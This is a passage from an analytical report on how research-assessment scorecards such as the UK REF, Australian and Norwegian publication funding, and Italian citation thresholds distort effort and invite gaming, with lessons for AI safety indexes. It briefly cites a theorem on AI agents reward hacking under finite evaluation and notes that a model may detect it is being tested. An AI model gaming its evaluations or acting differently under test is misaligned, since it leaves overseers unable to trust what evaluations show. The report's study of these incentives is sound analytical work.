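| Gives the score full weight | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 20 |
| Gives it full weight and works harder | 100 | 25 | 15.0 | 25 |
| Cares only about the score | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |

The loss depends heavily on how much the developer wants the points. A developer that cared only about its score would behave like the builder and lose 29 per cent of its true safety. If it gave the score only a tenth of the weight, the scored part would rise by nearly 5 per cent and true safety would fall by about 0.1 per cent. The loss is so small because, near an even split, the last units on each side are worth about the same, so moving a few makes little difference. This is mildly reassuring about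 AI scorecards, since no money is attached to them.

A scorecard may also lead a company to do more safety work in total. With an 80/20 split, true safety returns to 14.1 once total effort reaches about 111 units, and any further effort is a net gain. At 125 units, true safety is 6 per cent higher than it was without a scorecard, although unscored work gets only half the effort it used to. A scorecard can therefore be worth having even if it skews effort.

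The skew does far more damage if safety is only as good as its weaker part. This may be true of testing a model and protecting it from theft, since a thief could retrain a stolen copy to remove its safeguards, however well the developer had tested them. If true safety is the smaller of *s* and *u*, an 80/20 split lowers it from 50 to 20. A developer that kept this split would need 250 units of effort to get back to 50.

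A developer that understood this would not choose an 80/20 split. Starting from an even split, each unit it moved would reduce safety by one unit and raise the score by only about 0.07. The danger comes from developers that misjudge how their safeguards depend on one another, or that leave the score to a team responsible for nothing else.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a more general version of the 80/20 result. They show that if an agent has a fixed budget of effort, responds to its evaluation, and does work with more kinds of quality than its evaluators check, it will put too little effort into the unchecked kinds. The theorem is about AI agents, not the companies that build them, and because it assumes a fixed budget, it doesn't cover cases where scoring increases total effort.

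### Teaching

De Philippis (2021), in *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, used a natural experiment to study how university professors responded to stronger incentives to do research. The professors moved effort from teaching to research, as the multitask model predicts. But the tighter requirements also led weaker researchers to leave, and they tended to be weaker teachers too. The shift in effort hurt teaching while the departures helped it, so the overall effect on the university's teaching was ambiguous.

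A model with a single worker leaves out this second effect because it can't represent changes in who does the job. This is a guess, but at an AI company the effect could make things worse if the people who left were good at work that earned no points.

This is the strongest evidence on teaching here, because De Philippis studied an actual change in incentives. Those incentives applied to individual academics, so they resemble the pressure that British managers apply before a REF more than they resemble the national funding formula.

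### Teaching-only contracts

British universities also changed who was supposed to do research. For REF 2021, they had to submit everyone with "significant responsibility for research", whereas before they could leave people out. A lecturer whose publications would rate two stars or lower earned the department no funding for outputs and lowered its published quality profile. A university could avoid submitting that lecturer by moving them to a teaching-only contract.

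Times Higher Education's *Sudden shift to teaching-only contracts ahead of REF census* (2020) reported that at two institutions, the number of full-time staff without research duties had risen sevenfold in a year. The following year was the last before the census date, which fixed who had to be submitted. That year, the University of Suffolk reclassified about 100 people, roughly two-thirds of its full-time academics, and confirmed to Times Higher Education that this was related to the REF. At Northampton, the teaching-only share rose from 2 to 67 per cent, which the university put down to a wider review of contracts. Keele and Newcastle had much smaller increases and denied any link to the REF.

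In Times Higher Education's *Teaching-only contracts*, Jo Grady, the general secretary of the University and College Union, blamed "perverse incentives" in the submission rules for forcing staff into different roles. In *The Two-Tier University*, Nanopoulos (2026) recalls that before the pandemic her department tried to move some researchers to teaching-only contracts, with the REF as the "unspoken backdrop". Grady has a side to defend as a union leader, and Nanopoulos describes only one department, but Suffolk's confirmation is hard to dismiss.

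The REF explains much less of the national trend. *Surge in number of staff with no research responsibility* (Research Professional News) reports that 35 per cent of UK academics had teaching-only contracts in 2021–22, up from 26 per cent in 2015–16. *Rise of teaching only contracts has reshaped the UK's academic workforce* (Thornborough, Roblero and Cullen, 2026) found that in the social sciences, humanities and arts, teaching-only staff increased by 49 per cent between 2012–13 and 2024–25, while staff who both taught and did research increased by 2 per cent.

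But student numbers in these subjects also rose by 23 per cent between 2015–16 and 2024–25. The government had removed its caps on student numbers in England and Wales, and universities had come to rely more on tuition fees. Universities would have needed more teachers even without the REF. In the latest year, the number of teaching-only staff fell by 5 per cent while universities were closing courses and cutting jobs.

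Andrew Jenkins and Alison Wolf think the REF held the trend back. Writing for LSE in 2022, they argue that British research funding encourages universities to employ people who both teach and do research, and that this has kept the divide between teaching and research less sharp than in the United States and Australia. They worked on a study that, according to Advance HE, used staffing data from 117 universities and case studies of six.

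They add that research-intensive universities wanted excellent researchers and often struggled to fill posts. As student numbers kept growing, the universities appointed short-term staff instead, often only to teach. King's College London points to another motive for hiring researchers: a university with a better research reputation can charge overseas students more. It then uses teaching-only staff to cover for academics whose grants have bought them out of teaching.

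Both accounts can be true. A university that earns a lot from research has good reason to hire people who both teach and do research, while one that earns little may prefer not to submit its weaker researchers. This would fit the pattern before REF 2021, when the biggest shifts were mainly at teaching-focused universities.

These teaching-only contracts don't necessarily make teaching worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a similar separation, with easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that whoever does the unmeasured work has no bonus to chase. A lecturer with no research to submit has less reason to neglect students. The contracts harm research and careers instead, because staff on them who still do research typically get no support for it, as Thornborough and colleagues point out, and their publications usually can't count in the REF.

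### Applied research and academic service

To study other kinds of unscored work, researchers have mostly had to ask people about it. In *Evaluation practices and effects of indicator use*, de Rijcke and colleagues cite a worldwide survey of demographers by van Dalen and Henkens. The survey suggested that rewarding individual productivity had harmed two traditional academic tasks, refereeing papers and translating research for policymakers. An academic who stops refereeing saves time but harms the journal and its readers.

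The evidence on applied work is similar. McNay studied the effects of the 1996 exercise and found that some research managers had "actively discouraged" publication in professional journals. In an exploratory study of British education departments, Wilson and Holligan found that people thought performance indicators favoured academic research and publications over applied research, professional writing and teaching. Neither finding shows how much less applied work academics did.

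Publication records are firmer evidence but cover less. At Uppsala University in Sweden, Hammarfelt and de Rijcke found that scholars in the arts faculty were publishing more journal articles in English. These scholars may have been writing less for Swedish readers, but a count of English articles can't establish that. De Rijcke and colleagues complain that many studies in this field predict effects instead of documenting them, which seems fair, particularly for effects on local and applied research.

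The largest survey on the REF clearly shows a further weakness of surveys. Manville, d'Angelo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers*, surveyed 3,080 academics while universities were preparing their submissions. Most thought the REF had made research in their community less novel and less true to researchers' own interests, yet most also said it had not influenced their own research. Perhaps people exaggerate the REF's effect on their colleagues, or fail to notice its effect on themselves. People with strong views may also have been more likely to respond, as Manville and colleagues acknowledge.

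In the same survey, most respondents thought the REF had increased the public relevance of research. Since 2014 the REF has given substantial credit for impact outside universities, which previously earned none. If the respondents are right, effort again moved towards the work that was scored, as the multitask model predicts. This time it moved towards the kind of work that managers had discouraged in the 1990s.

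### What the AI Safety Index leaves out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges gaps in its index. It chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the institute can't assess that spending. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A company could do well on this by thoroughly testing whether its model can break into other people's computers, while leaving its own computers poorly defended.

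The institute also concedes that relying on documents may undervalue safety culture. Its reviewers see some signs of culture, such as how a company has treated whistleblowers, but they are much less likely to learn whether an engineer who wants to delay a launch is taken seriously.

Four of the nine indicators in the current harms domain are sets of safety benchmarks. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute lists several problems that benchmarks miss, including psychosis and self-harm linked to AI and damage to education and the environment. The indicator on safety incidents includes some cases that journalists or courts have made public, but the institute still expects the domain to understate the extent of harm.

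Under the multitask model, a company that wants a higher grade will put more effort into benchmark results and published policies, and less into its own security, its culture and the harms that no benchmark covers. For now this is only a prediction, and outsiders would struggle to notice such a shift because companies say little about how they divide their safety staff.

The effect should also vary with the kind of work, because unscored work may still bring rewards. A company whose weights are stolen loses one of its most valuable assets, so it has a commercial reason to protect them whatever the index measures. Companies probably have less commercial reason to work on safety culture. They have the least commercial reason to prevent slow, diffuse harms such as damage to education, which fall mostly on other people.

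### An account from inside Anthropic

Probably the most detailed evidence from an AI company concerns its own rules rather than an outside scorecard. Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, and the employee who had led the revision published a long personal account of it the same day. The old policy named levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards Anthropic should have in place at each. The employee felt that some of these requirements were "distorting our safety efforts".

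The employee's main example of success is protection against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. The policy called for strong protection against people using Anthropic's models to make chemical or biological weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate. Engineers had to build filters into the product and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose legitimate requests the filters had blocked. The employee believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without a very similar policy.

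This resembles the version of the worked example where total effort rises. But the employee is unsure whether the result justified the work, and asks whether moderate protection on more topics would have been better than very strong protection on a few.

The policy's results were more mixed for security. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, mainly limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make very large files such as model weights slow to steal. The employee considers these limits a reasonable bet and says the policy helped Anthropic build security capacity faster. But the focus on weights may have led the company to underinvest in the many small, "unsexy" improvements that help against all sorts of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights, which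 the employee considers unrealistic in the time available.

Protecting model weights earns no credit in the Future of Life Institute's index, but it was a central target under Anthropic's policy, where it may have crowded out other security work. The work a company neglects seems to depend more on what the measure being used leaves out than on the nature of the work.

The policy's higher levels caused a different problem. People generally took them to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to build this protection in time without pausing or drastically slowing development. Every unit of scored effort earns something in the worked example, but a pass-or-fail requirement that a company can't meet gives no credit for getting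 closer. The employee describes a choice between long shots that would probably waste resources and ordinary gradual improvement without the urgency of the earlier work.

The higher levels also put pressure on the risk assessments, because finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop. The employee felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but does not think the company made unreasonable judgments as a result.

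Having to explain decisions seems to have worked better. Anthropic wrote a public report on how it met its standard for jailbreaks and similar misuse, and writing it helped staff find the weakest points. Afterwards, when someone proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the next update.

Other companies could face the same incentive. California's fines and the scores that Stelling and colleagues give both depend on what a company has promised in its framework, so both encourage companies to concentrate on work they can specify in advance. The employee now thinks binding promises are harder to get right than they seemed in 2023, but concedes that a company with more flexibility is free to do nothing.

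The employee has an obvious interest in this account, having pushed for the revision for about a year while working for a company that the old policy might have forced to pause. The employee gives no figures for staff or spending, and says only that the focus on weights "may" have caused underinvestment elsewhere. But some of the account is awkward for the employee, who helped develop the original idea of such policies and takes responsibility for having emphasised weight security in the past.

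The security example is more credible than the complaints about the higher levels, because those complaints directly support Anthropic's decision to drop the implied commitment to pause, while the security example gives it little support. If a short list of measures drew attention away from the rest of security, Anthropic could have lengthened the list and kept the commitment.

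## Output counts and deadlines

Researchers can also change how they do the scored work. If a funder pays by the paper, researchers can write more papers, split one study into several papers (salami-slicing) or submit a paper before it is ready. There is good evidence that researchers publish more when funders count papers and that they hurry before a deadline, but almost no one has measured whether they split studies.

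### When Australia paid by the paper

Australia added publication counts to its university funding formula in 1995, with one unit for a refereed article and, later, five for a book. *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (Butler, 2004) divides the money by the number of units to get a value per unit of A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002, after the government had put far more money through the formula. *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) reports that many universities passed the money back to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it.

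Butler's most disputed claim comes from another article, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003). Australia's share of the papers in a leading index of scientific journals grew by 25 per cent in a decade. But between 1988 and 1993, its citation impact, roughly the number of citations per paper, fell from sixth to tenth in a ranking of developed countries. Butler blamed an "increased culture of evaluation" that rewarded universities for the number of papers they published, with little regard for quality.

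In the 2004 study, Butler examined where the extra papers had been published, sorting journals into four groups by how often their articles were cited and tracking Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
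| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

The share grew fastest in the least cited journals, as one would expect if an easy article earns as much as a hard one. But it also grew in the most cited journals, so some people took the figures as good news.

A made-up example shows how average quality could fall while good research increased. Suppose the universities publish 100 papers in each group, and each paper receives eight citations in the top group, four in the second, two in the third and one in the last. If each group then grows at the rate Butler found, the total rises from 400 papers to 598. Total citations rise by a third, from 1,500 to 1,994, but citations per paper fall by 11 per cent, from 3.75 to 3.33. This can happen without anyone neglecting a good paper. Butler objected that the government had meant to reward quality but was paying for quantity.

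Butler also tested other explanations for the growth. New universities accounted for less than a third of it, and staff numbers grew no faster after the government began collecting publication data than before. The formula did not cover hospitals, government agencies or CSIRO, the national research organisation, and none of them showed a similar upturn at that time. The comparison is imperfect because CSIRO, for example, was under growing pressure to find outside income. Still, this is decent evidence that something specific to universities was raising output.

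The response varied between universities. Adelaide's share tripled in the least cited journals and rose by 23 per cent in the most cited ones. At Queensland the two increases were almost equal, at 82 and 78 per cent. Butler's explanation is that academics also face promotion committees, grant panels and the standards of their own disciplines, which may reward different things.

In 1999 the government accepted the criticism and proposed to drop publication counts, but it kept them after the universities' association objected. More than half of the universities were getting more than the formula's nominal 10 per cent of their money through publications, so they had an obvious interest in keeping the counts.

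### The dispute over quality

van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series and rejected the claim that impact had declined. They found little sign of a decline even when they reconstructed Butler's own data. Australia's share of the world's papers and the quality of its research both rose after the government introduced performance-based funding. They conclude that if paying for output affects quality at all, it improves it.

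The dates also count against Butler's explanation. Universities first reported their publications in 1993, and the 1996 funding round used papers from 1993 and 1994. By then, Australia had already fallen from sixth to tenth place. LabOnline's *The performance of Australian science*, a news report on an earlier book by Butler, dates the decline to the second half of the 1980s and adds that the citation rate rose in line with publications during the 1990s. The funding formula didn't exist in the 1980s, so it can't have caused that decline. A vaguer "culture of evaluation" might have started earlier, but that explanation is much harder to test.

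The increase in output fits the dates better, though not perfectly. Butler places the turning point after 1989–93, while Wang and Hicks place it before the new funding system, when the universities were expanding. Butler used overlapping five-year periods, so it is hard to identify a single year.

The reanalysis's finding of no decline is more convincing than its suggestion that the formula improved quality. Citation records also improved in almost every EU member state, whether or not it had this kind of funding, so Australia's might have improved anyway. A longer series also covers more policy changes, including the large increase in formula funding after 2001.

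The argument continued in the journals. Ben Martin's commentary, "When social scientists disagree", drew at least one further letter. In a related dispute, Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) compared the Norwegian and Australian systems in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* and concluded that Norway's worked better. Two of Butler's critics replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* that the comparison's own evidence contradicted this conclusion.

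### Norway and the search for slicing

Schneider recounts in *Publications or Citations* that the designers of Norway's system knew about Butler's work and tried to avoid the same result. In Australia, a researcher who split one article into three tripled its value. Norway gave triple points for articles in prestigious journals, so a researcher who split one of these into ordinary articles needed at least four to earn more points. Co-authors also divided the points, so adding names to a paper did not increase its total. Splitting an article still earned more points if every part appeared in a journal of the same level as the original.

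Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator*, found that total publication points rose by 82 per cent between 2004 and 2012, although the indicator distributed only about 2 per cent of the universities' and colleges' funding. Papers in Web of Science, a large journal database, rose by 69 per cent. That growth had begun before the indicator, and research budgets also rose sharply over the same years. But output grew faster than resources, so the evaluators judged that the indicator had probably contributed.

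They found no evidence of salami-slicing, and citation impact stayed about the same. Much of the growth came from people who had rarely published before. The number of researchers who published in a given year nearly tripled, while research staff increased by about a fifth. Among those who published, the average number of papers rose by only 20 per cent in ordinary journals and 10 per cent in prestigious ones. Their average number of points fell by 9 per cent, most likely because more authors were sharing each paper. These figures aren't quite consistent, because nearly three times as many people earning 9 per cent fewer points each would have raised total points by about 150 per cent. The near-tripling may therefore come from a different way of counting.

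The Norwegian universities had asked the evaluators to look at the length of articles and books, so checking for slicing was part of their brief. This is the most direct test of slicing available, and the evaluators found no sign of it in national trends, though they accept that individuals may behave badly without affecting those trends.

Elsewhere, people assert salami-slicing much more often than they measure it. A rise in the number of papers doesn't establish it, since longer hours, more co-authors or people publishing for the first time could cause the same rise. Testing for it would require checking whether papers have become shorter, or whether several papers report on the same data. Denmark adopted Norway's system with few changes, but Schneider's study of it covers which universities gained, not slicing. In South Africa, the state subsidises universities according to their output,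 and the Mail & Guardian reports that some universities, including the University of Johannesburg, pass the money to the researchers responsible. That gives researchers a motive to slice but is not evidence that they do. The Czech system is among the better studied, yet a policy brief from Technopolis still finds little evidence about whether or how such systems work.

### Britain changes the rules

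Henk Moed's 2008 study tracked what British scientists published as the assessment rules changed. Before the 1992 exercise, the assessors asked for total publication counts, and British scientists published substantially more articles. For the 1996 exercise, they announced a shift from quantity to quality, and British scientists gradually published more in highly cited journals.

The years before the 2001 exercise support the argument less strongly. Universities increased their numbers of active researchers, and staff wrote more papers together, but their combined productivity did not rise. A joint paper can appear on several people's lists, so co-authorship can make more people look active without producing more research. Moed saw this as a shift back towards quantity, but the assessors had not gone back to counting papers, and co-authorship was growing for other reasons too.

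### Hurrying before the deadline

By the 2008 exercise, British rules limited most researchers to four outputs each. A fifth article added nothing directly, but a researcher with only three had a strong reason to publish another before the deadline.

In *Short-term incentives of research evaluations*, Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues (2023) studied 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers. Those that came out just before an assessment deadline received substantially fewer citations than those that came out just after, and appeared in journals with lower impact factors (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles). Both trends reversed abruptly after the deadlines. The study covered four exercises, according to Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows*. Researchers published more papers before each deadline,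 and those papers stopped attracting citations sooner and were more likely to be retracted.

*Looming REF deadlines lead to a rush in publication*, an early version of the study by Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues, reports that the number of submitted outputs was 35 per cent higher for the year before the 2008 deadline than for the year after. By 2016, the papers from the year before had 12 per cent fewer citations than those from the year after, even though they had been out longer.

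Researchers could produce the 35 per cent gap by publishing some work earlier, without writing any more. If they normally publish 100 outputs a year and bring 15 forward by a few months to meet the deadline, the year before it has 115 outputs and the year after has 85, a gap of 35 per cent.

Steven Hill, then head of research policy at the English funding council, objected that the lower citations could come from how universities choose what to submit. *In response* (Hill, 2018) points out that universities chose among their 2007 papers almost immediately, before anyone could know how many citations each would get. They chose among their 2008 papers in 2013, when they could pick the ones with many citations. The 2008 papers would then look better even if the work in both years was equally good. Hill also saw no sudden changes in official figures on the total number of British papers or their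 citations.

This was a good objection to the early version, which relied mainly on submitted work. Groen-Xu and colleagues answered that the papers from before the deadline had also appeared in lower-impact journals, and that researchers can look up a journal's impact factor before they send it a paper. The published study answers the objection better because its sample is about nine times as large, at 3.6 million publications. Four exercises with roughly 200,000 outputs each would supply only about 800,000, so most of the sample can't be work that universities had picked for submission.

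Two comparisons help rule out other causes. No other country's share of the world's papers changed so abruptly around the British deadlines, so a worldwide trend is unlikely. The same researchers published more steadily in years they spent outside the UK, which is evidence that the pattern doesn't come from a natural rhythm in their work. However, a year abroad can change their work in other ways.

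It is harder to establish that the research itself got worse. A researcher with time can try a leading journal first and move down the list after each rejection, while someone facing a deadline may start with a journal that is likely to accept. The same paper would then appear in a less prominent journal and attract fewer readers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the early version still found fewer citations after adjusting for the journal. Researchers who already had enough outputs might also have held back a strong paper until the next period began. That would lower quality just before the deadline and raise it just after, with no overall loss. The retractions are a better sign of haste, though holding back strong papers could also leave a weaker set of papers before the deadline.

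Even if researchers do rush, the study can't measure the total harm from deadlines, because there is no Britain without them to compare with. Groen-Xu and colleagues suggest varying the length of the cycle by field rather than abolishing assessment, because they say science could do worse without it. The rush was strongest in slow fields such as history, and stronger for books than for articles.

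The rush was also stronger in departments that relied less on REF money, which is the opposite of what one would expect if funding were the main cause. Careers and reputation are more likely causes, so a scorecard might also produce a rush even with no money attached.

### What an AI company could slice

Safety papers are AI companies' closest equivalent to university research outputs, and some scorecards give credit for them. The Future of Life Institute shows its reviewers a list of each company's publications. A company could lengthen that list by splitting its papers into shorter ones. There is no good evidence that any company has done this to please a rater, and it would take a lot of work for very little credit. Researchers may also split papers to help their own careers, so a rise in short papers would not establish that a scorecard had caused it.

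Whether a company can raise its score by slicing its work into more documents depends on the scoring method. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company gains nothing by publishing several documents about the same item. Stelling and colleagues avoid the problem by reading only the safety framework, much as the REF does by limiting outputs. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard is more vulnerable to slicing because its reviewers form an overall judgment of a file of evidence. A long file might impress them, though seven experts who know the field may be hard to fool.

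Longer documents don't guarantee better testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. The three had slightly improved their model cards (reports on particular models), but one reviewer warned that the tests behind them still missed basic standards of risk assessment. This gap between reporting and testing could come from the index or equally from the difficulty of the tests.

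### What an AI company could rush

There is some evidence that companies publish to a timetable. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of that month, and Google DeepMind published an update. This looks much like the bunching of papers before a British research assessment deadline, though it came from a promise to governments, not a scorecard.

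It is less clear that the deadline made the frameworks worse. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published their first frameworks in 2023, later received the two highest scores from Stelling and colleagues. But Google DeepMind also had a framework before the Seoul summit, and it scored slightly below Meta, which published just before the deadline. The companies that started early may also have cared more about safety.

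Timing effects are easiest to see in the transparency index. In 2025, companies added information after seeing their draft scores, so they were responding to the index's timetable. The added information was not necessarily rushed or thin, and that year's stricter items should have made perfunctory answers less useful.

A last-minute rush is only a prediction for the Future of Life Institute's index. The reviewers received their evidence on 3 June 2026, so a company had some reason to publish a new policy in May rather than late June. Google DeepMind and Meta updated their frameworks between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, and Anthropic replaced its own in February. The index may not have influenced these changes, since California's law took effect during the same period and companies also revise policies when they launch new models.

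The index will probably cause less rushing than Britain's exercises did. Researchers who missed the 2008 deadline had to wait six years for the next exercise. The last three editions of the index came out five and seven months apart, so a company that misses one can be in the next within the year. Legal deadlines are stricter, and New York's requirements, which begin on 1 January 2027, may produce another cluster of documents.

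A product launch probably puts more pressure on safety testing than any scorecard does. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 on time but published its safety information later, and Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, criticised the company for releasing the model without it. The REF, by contrast, doesn't count papers that appear after its deadline.

Frequent grading can also discourage long projects. The British evidence suggests that a deadline does the most harm to work that can't be finished before it. Groen-Xu thinks a five-year cycle may matter little in a fast field like computer science, but can be very disruptive for projects that take more than five years. AI scorecards come out far more often, while a serious improvement in a company's security can take a year or two. A safety team that wanted something to show in every edition would do better to revise a policy or run another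 set of benchmarks than to start on one of these improvements. This is also a prediction, and it depends on how much the company cares about its grade.

Outsiders could test parts of this by comparing the dates of policy revisions and model cards with the raters' cut-offs and with product launches. They could also check whether companies corrected documents published just before a cut-off more often than other documents. The Groen-Xu study covered millions of papers and four deadlines. Scorecards cover about a dozen companies and have had only a few editions each, so these tests could detect only a very large effect for now.

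## Selective submission and inflated indicators

A university can game an assessment by choosing what the assessors see or by raising an indicator directly. Before 2021, British universities could leave weaker researchers out of the assessment and hire stronger ones just before the deadline. In Italy, researchers needed citations for promotion and could supply some themselves. AI companies have similar opportunities when outsiders test their models. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which is a complication universities don't face.

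### Leaving people out

Suppose a department preparing for the RAE or REF 2014 has ten researchers with four outputs each. Six have two four-star and two three-star outputs each, and the other four have only two-star work. The table shows the department's average under different submissions. It also shows its funding units for outputs, using the current weights and ignoring the adjustments for subject and London.

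| Submission | Outputs | Average stars | Funding units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten researchers | 40 | 2.9 | 15 |
| The strongest six | 24 | 3.5 | 15 |
| All ten, under the 2021 rules | 25 | 3.3 | 22.8 |

Leaving out the four weaker researchers raises the average from 2.9 to 3.5. The department loses no funding for outputs, because two-star work earns none. It would lose some funding for impact and environment, which also depended on how many staff it submitted. Harris, Mate-Sanchez-Val and Ruiz Marín (2024), in *Institutional ‘gaming’ involving staff turnover during recent research evaluation exercises*, put this loss at £5,274 a year per person in business and management at Durham and £11,211 at Cambridge, at 2016–17 rates. At Durham's rate, the imaginary department would give up about £21,000 a year for a much better place in the league tables.

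Those tables ranked departments by their averages, and the results fed into guides for prospective students. A rival that submitted all ten of its researchers and averaged 3.2 would have ranked lower, even though its research was better overall. Readers could learn little from a department's average without knowing what share of its staff it had submitted. Many Russell Group universities did not submit all their staff in 2008, and in 2014 universities became more likely to exclude people they expected to score poorly.

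When universities had to submit all their researchers in 2021, they selected papers instead. The imaginary department could submit one two-star output from each of its four weaker researchers and fill the other 21 places with the best work of the strong six. Its average would be 3.3, without anyone writing a better article. Nationally, panels gave four stars to 36.3 per cent of outputs in 2021, up from 22.9 per cent in 2014. Some, perhaps much, of that increase came from the new submission rules.

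### Hiring before the deadline

Until 2021, a researcher's publications counted only for the university that employed the researcher on the census date. A university could hire a professor a few months before that date and take credit for years of work done elsewhere. Harris and colleagues looked for this pattern in national staff records from 2004–05 to 2019–20. They concentrated on professors at the 24 Russell Group universities, where hiring followed the assessments most closely. For each year, they estimated a professor's chance of joining British universities, moving from one to another, or leaving, adjusting for age, salary, subject and other factors.

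| Period | Newcomers | Movers | Leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 to 2008–09 (after the 2007 census date) | −4.8 | −0.7 | +2.3 |
| 2008–09 to 2012–13 (before the 2013 census date) | +3.7 | +0.7 | −2.3 |
| 2012–13 to 2014–15 (after the 2013 census date) | −2.7 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| 2014–15 to 2019–20 (before the 2020 census date) | −0.9 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. In an average year 2.4 per cent of the professors were newcomers, 1.5 per cent were movers and 5.2 per cent were leavers, so the swings before 2015 were very large by comparison. About 60 per cent of the movers came from other Russell Group universities, so much of the hiring moved professors among the same 24 institutions, which could change the rankings without adding to British research as a whole.

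The pattern is clearest around REF 2014, when hiring rose and departures fell before the census date, and both trends then reversed. The evidence for the 2008 exercise is weaker. Harris and colleagues found that the unadjusted number of hires rose before the census date, but their records begin only three years earlier, and the adjusted chance of being a newcomer was highest in the first year. The evidence is therefore mostly the fall in hiring afterwards, to which the financial crisis may also have contributed.

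Hiring did not rise before REF 2021. The pandemic probably held it back in the last few months before the census date of July 2020, but that can't be why hiring was flat in the two years before that. At the same stage of the previous cycle, hiring had already risen a good deal.

Several rule changes might explain the difference. The best known is that a researcher's old and new employers could now both claim a publication. This alone seems a weak reason to stop hiring, because the new employer still got the credit. It mainly protected the university the researcher had left. A department could also submit up to five outputs from each of its stars, which raised averages everywhere and made hiring another one less valuable. Impact case studies counted for more, and they stayed with the university where the work was done.

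The rules on part-time contracts became stricter too. In earlier exercises, a university could hire a professor at a fifth of full time and submit their publications. For 2021, it had to show evidence that staff on contracts of 20 to 29 per cent had a substantive connection with the department, or risk having their outputs removed from the submission.

The financial return on hiring a star professor also fell. For business and management, Harris and colleagues compared the extra funding one four-star professor would bring in with the median cost of employing a professor who had moved from another university.

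| Funding year | Extra funding per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | £43,208 | £89,790 |
| 2016–17 | £43,264 | £116,550 |
| 2022–23 | £23,946 | £108,240 |

Even in the cycles when hiring was strongest, the extra funding covered less than half the cost of the hires. Professors also teach and win grants, so these hires were not necessarily a mistake. But Harris and colleagues conclude that universities were hiring largely for reputation. If so, an assessment can lead institutions to game it even when doing so costs more than the funding it brings in.

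Harris and colleagues leave open which change ended the cycle, because the rules and the funding all changed at the same time and their data can't separate the effects.

### Italian self-citations

Italian scientists need a national qualification for promotion, and two of its three thresholds depend on citations, including self-citations. Scientists can easily raise their h-index by citing themselves. A scientist with ten papers cited nine times each has an h-index of nine, and one new article that cites all ten raises it to ten.

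Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect across the whole country. They measured what they called "inwardness":

inwardness = (citations from papers with an author in the same country ÷ all citations) × 100

They used a national measure because it would also pick up "citation clubs", whose members agree to cite one another. Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.2 for the G10, a group of eleven rich countries that includes Italy. Between 2008 and 2016, Italy's rose by 8.3 points and the average by 4.0. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields. Working with foreigners raises a country's inwardness, but Italy's international collaboration had not grown unusually fast.

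The rise began around 2010, slightly before the government announced the new criteria in 2011. Baccini and colleagues explain that this is because researchers cite papers from earlier years. Someone who started to cite themselves more in 2012 would raise the inwardness of their papers from 2009 and 2010.

In *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) deny that there was a surge, at least among leading scientists. They used a list of the 100,000 or so most cited scientists in the world in 2017, of whom 2,303 were Italian, and divided each person's self-citations by their citations from everyone else. The Italians' ratios were similar to those of the Germans, French and Japanese on the list.

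But 48 of the Italians, or 2.08 per cent, had at least as many self-citations as outside citations. In the other five countries the share ranged from 0.21 to 0.56 per cent. D'Antuono and Ciavarella treat these 48 as a tiny minority and say they don't know whether the difference between countries is statistically significant. But at the highest rate among the other countries, there would have been about 13 such Italians, and the difference between 13 and 48 is far too large to be due to chance.

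They also compare the 2017 list with one that covers whole careers, and find no increase in Italian self-citation. This is a poor test of whether behaviour changed, because the career list also covers the years after the reform and includes some different people. The world's most cited scientists also had little need to inflate their figures, because the Italian agency first set the thresholds at the median for professors already in post. They may well be right that most elite Italian scientists cite themselves about as much as their peers abroad, but this doesn't show what happened among people near the thresholds.

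Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, object to inwardness as a measure. If an Italian and an American write a paper together, a citation from any other American counts as an Italian self-citation. A country's inwardness can also rise because foreigners cite it less, even if its own researchers cite themselves no more than before. The national figures include people the citation thresholds never applied to, such as historians and company scientists.

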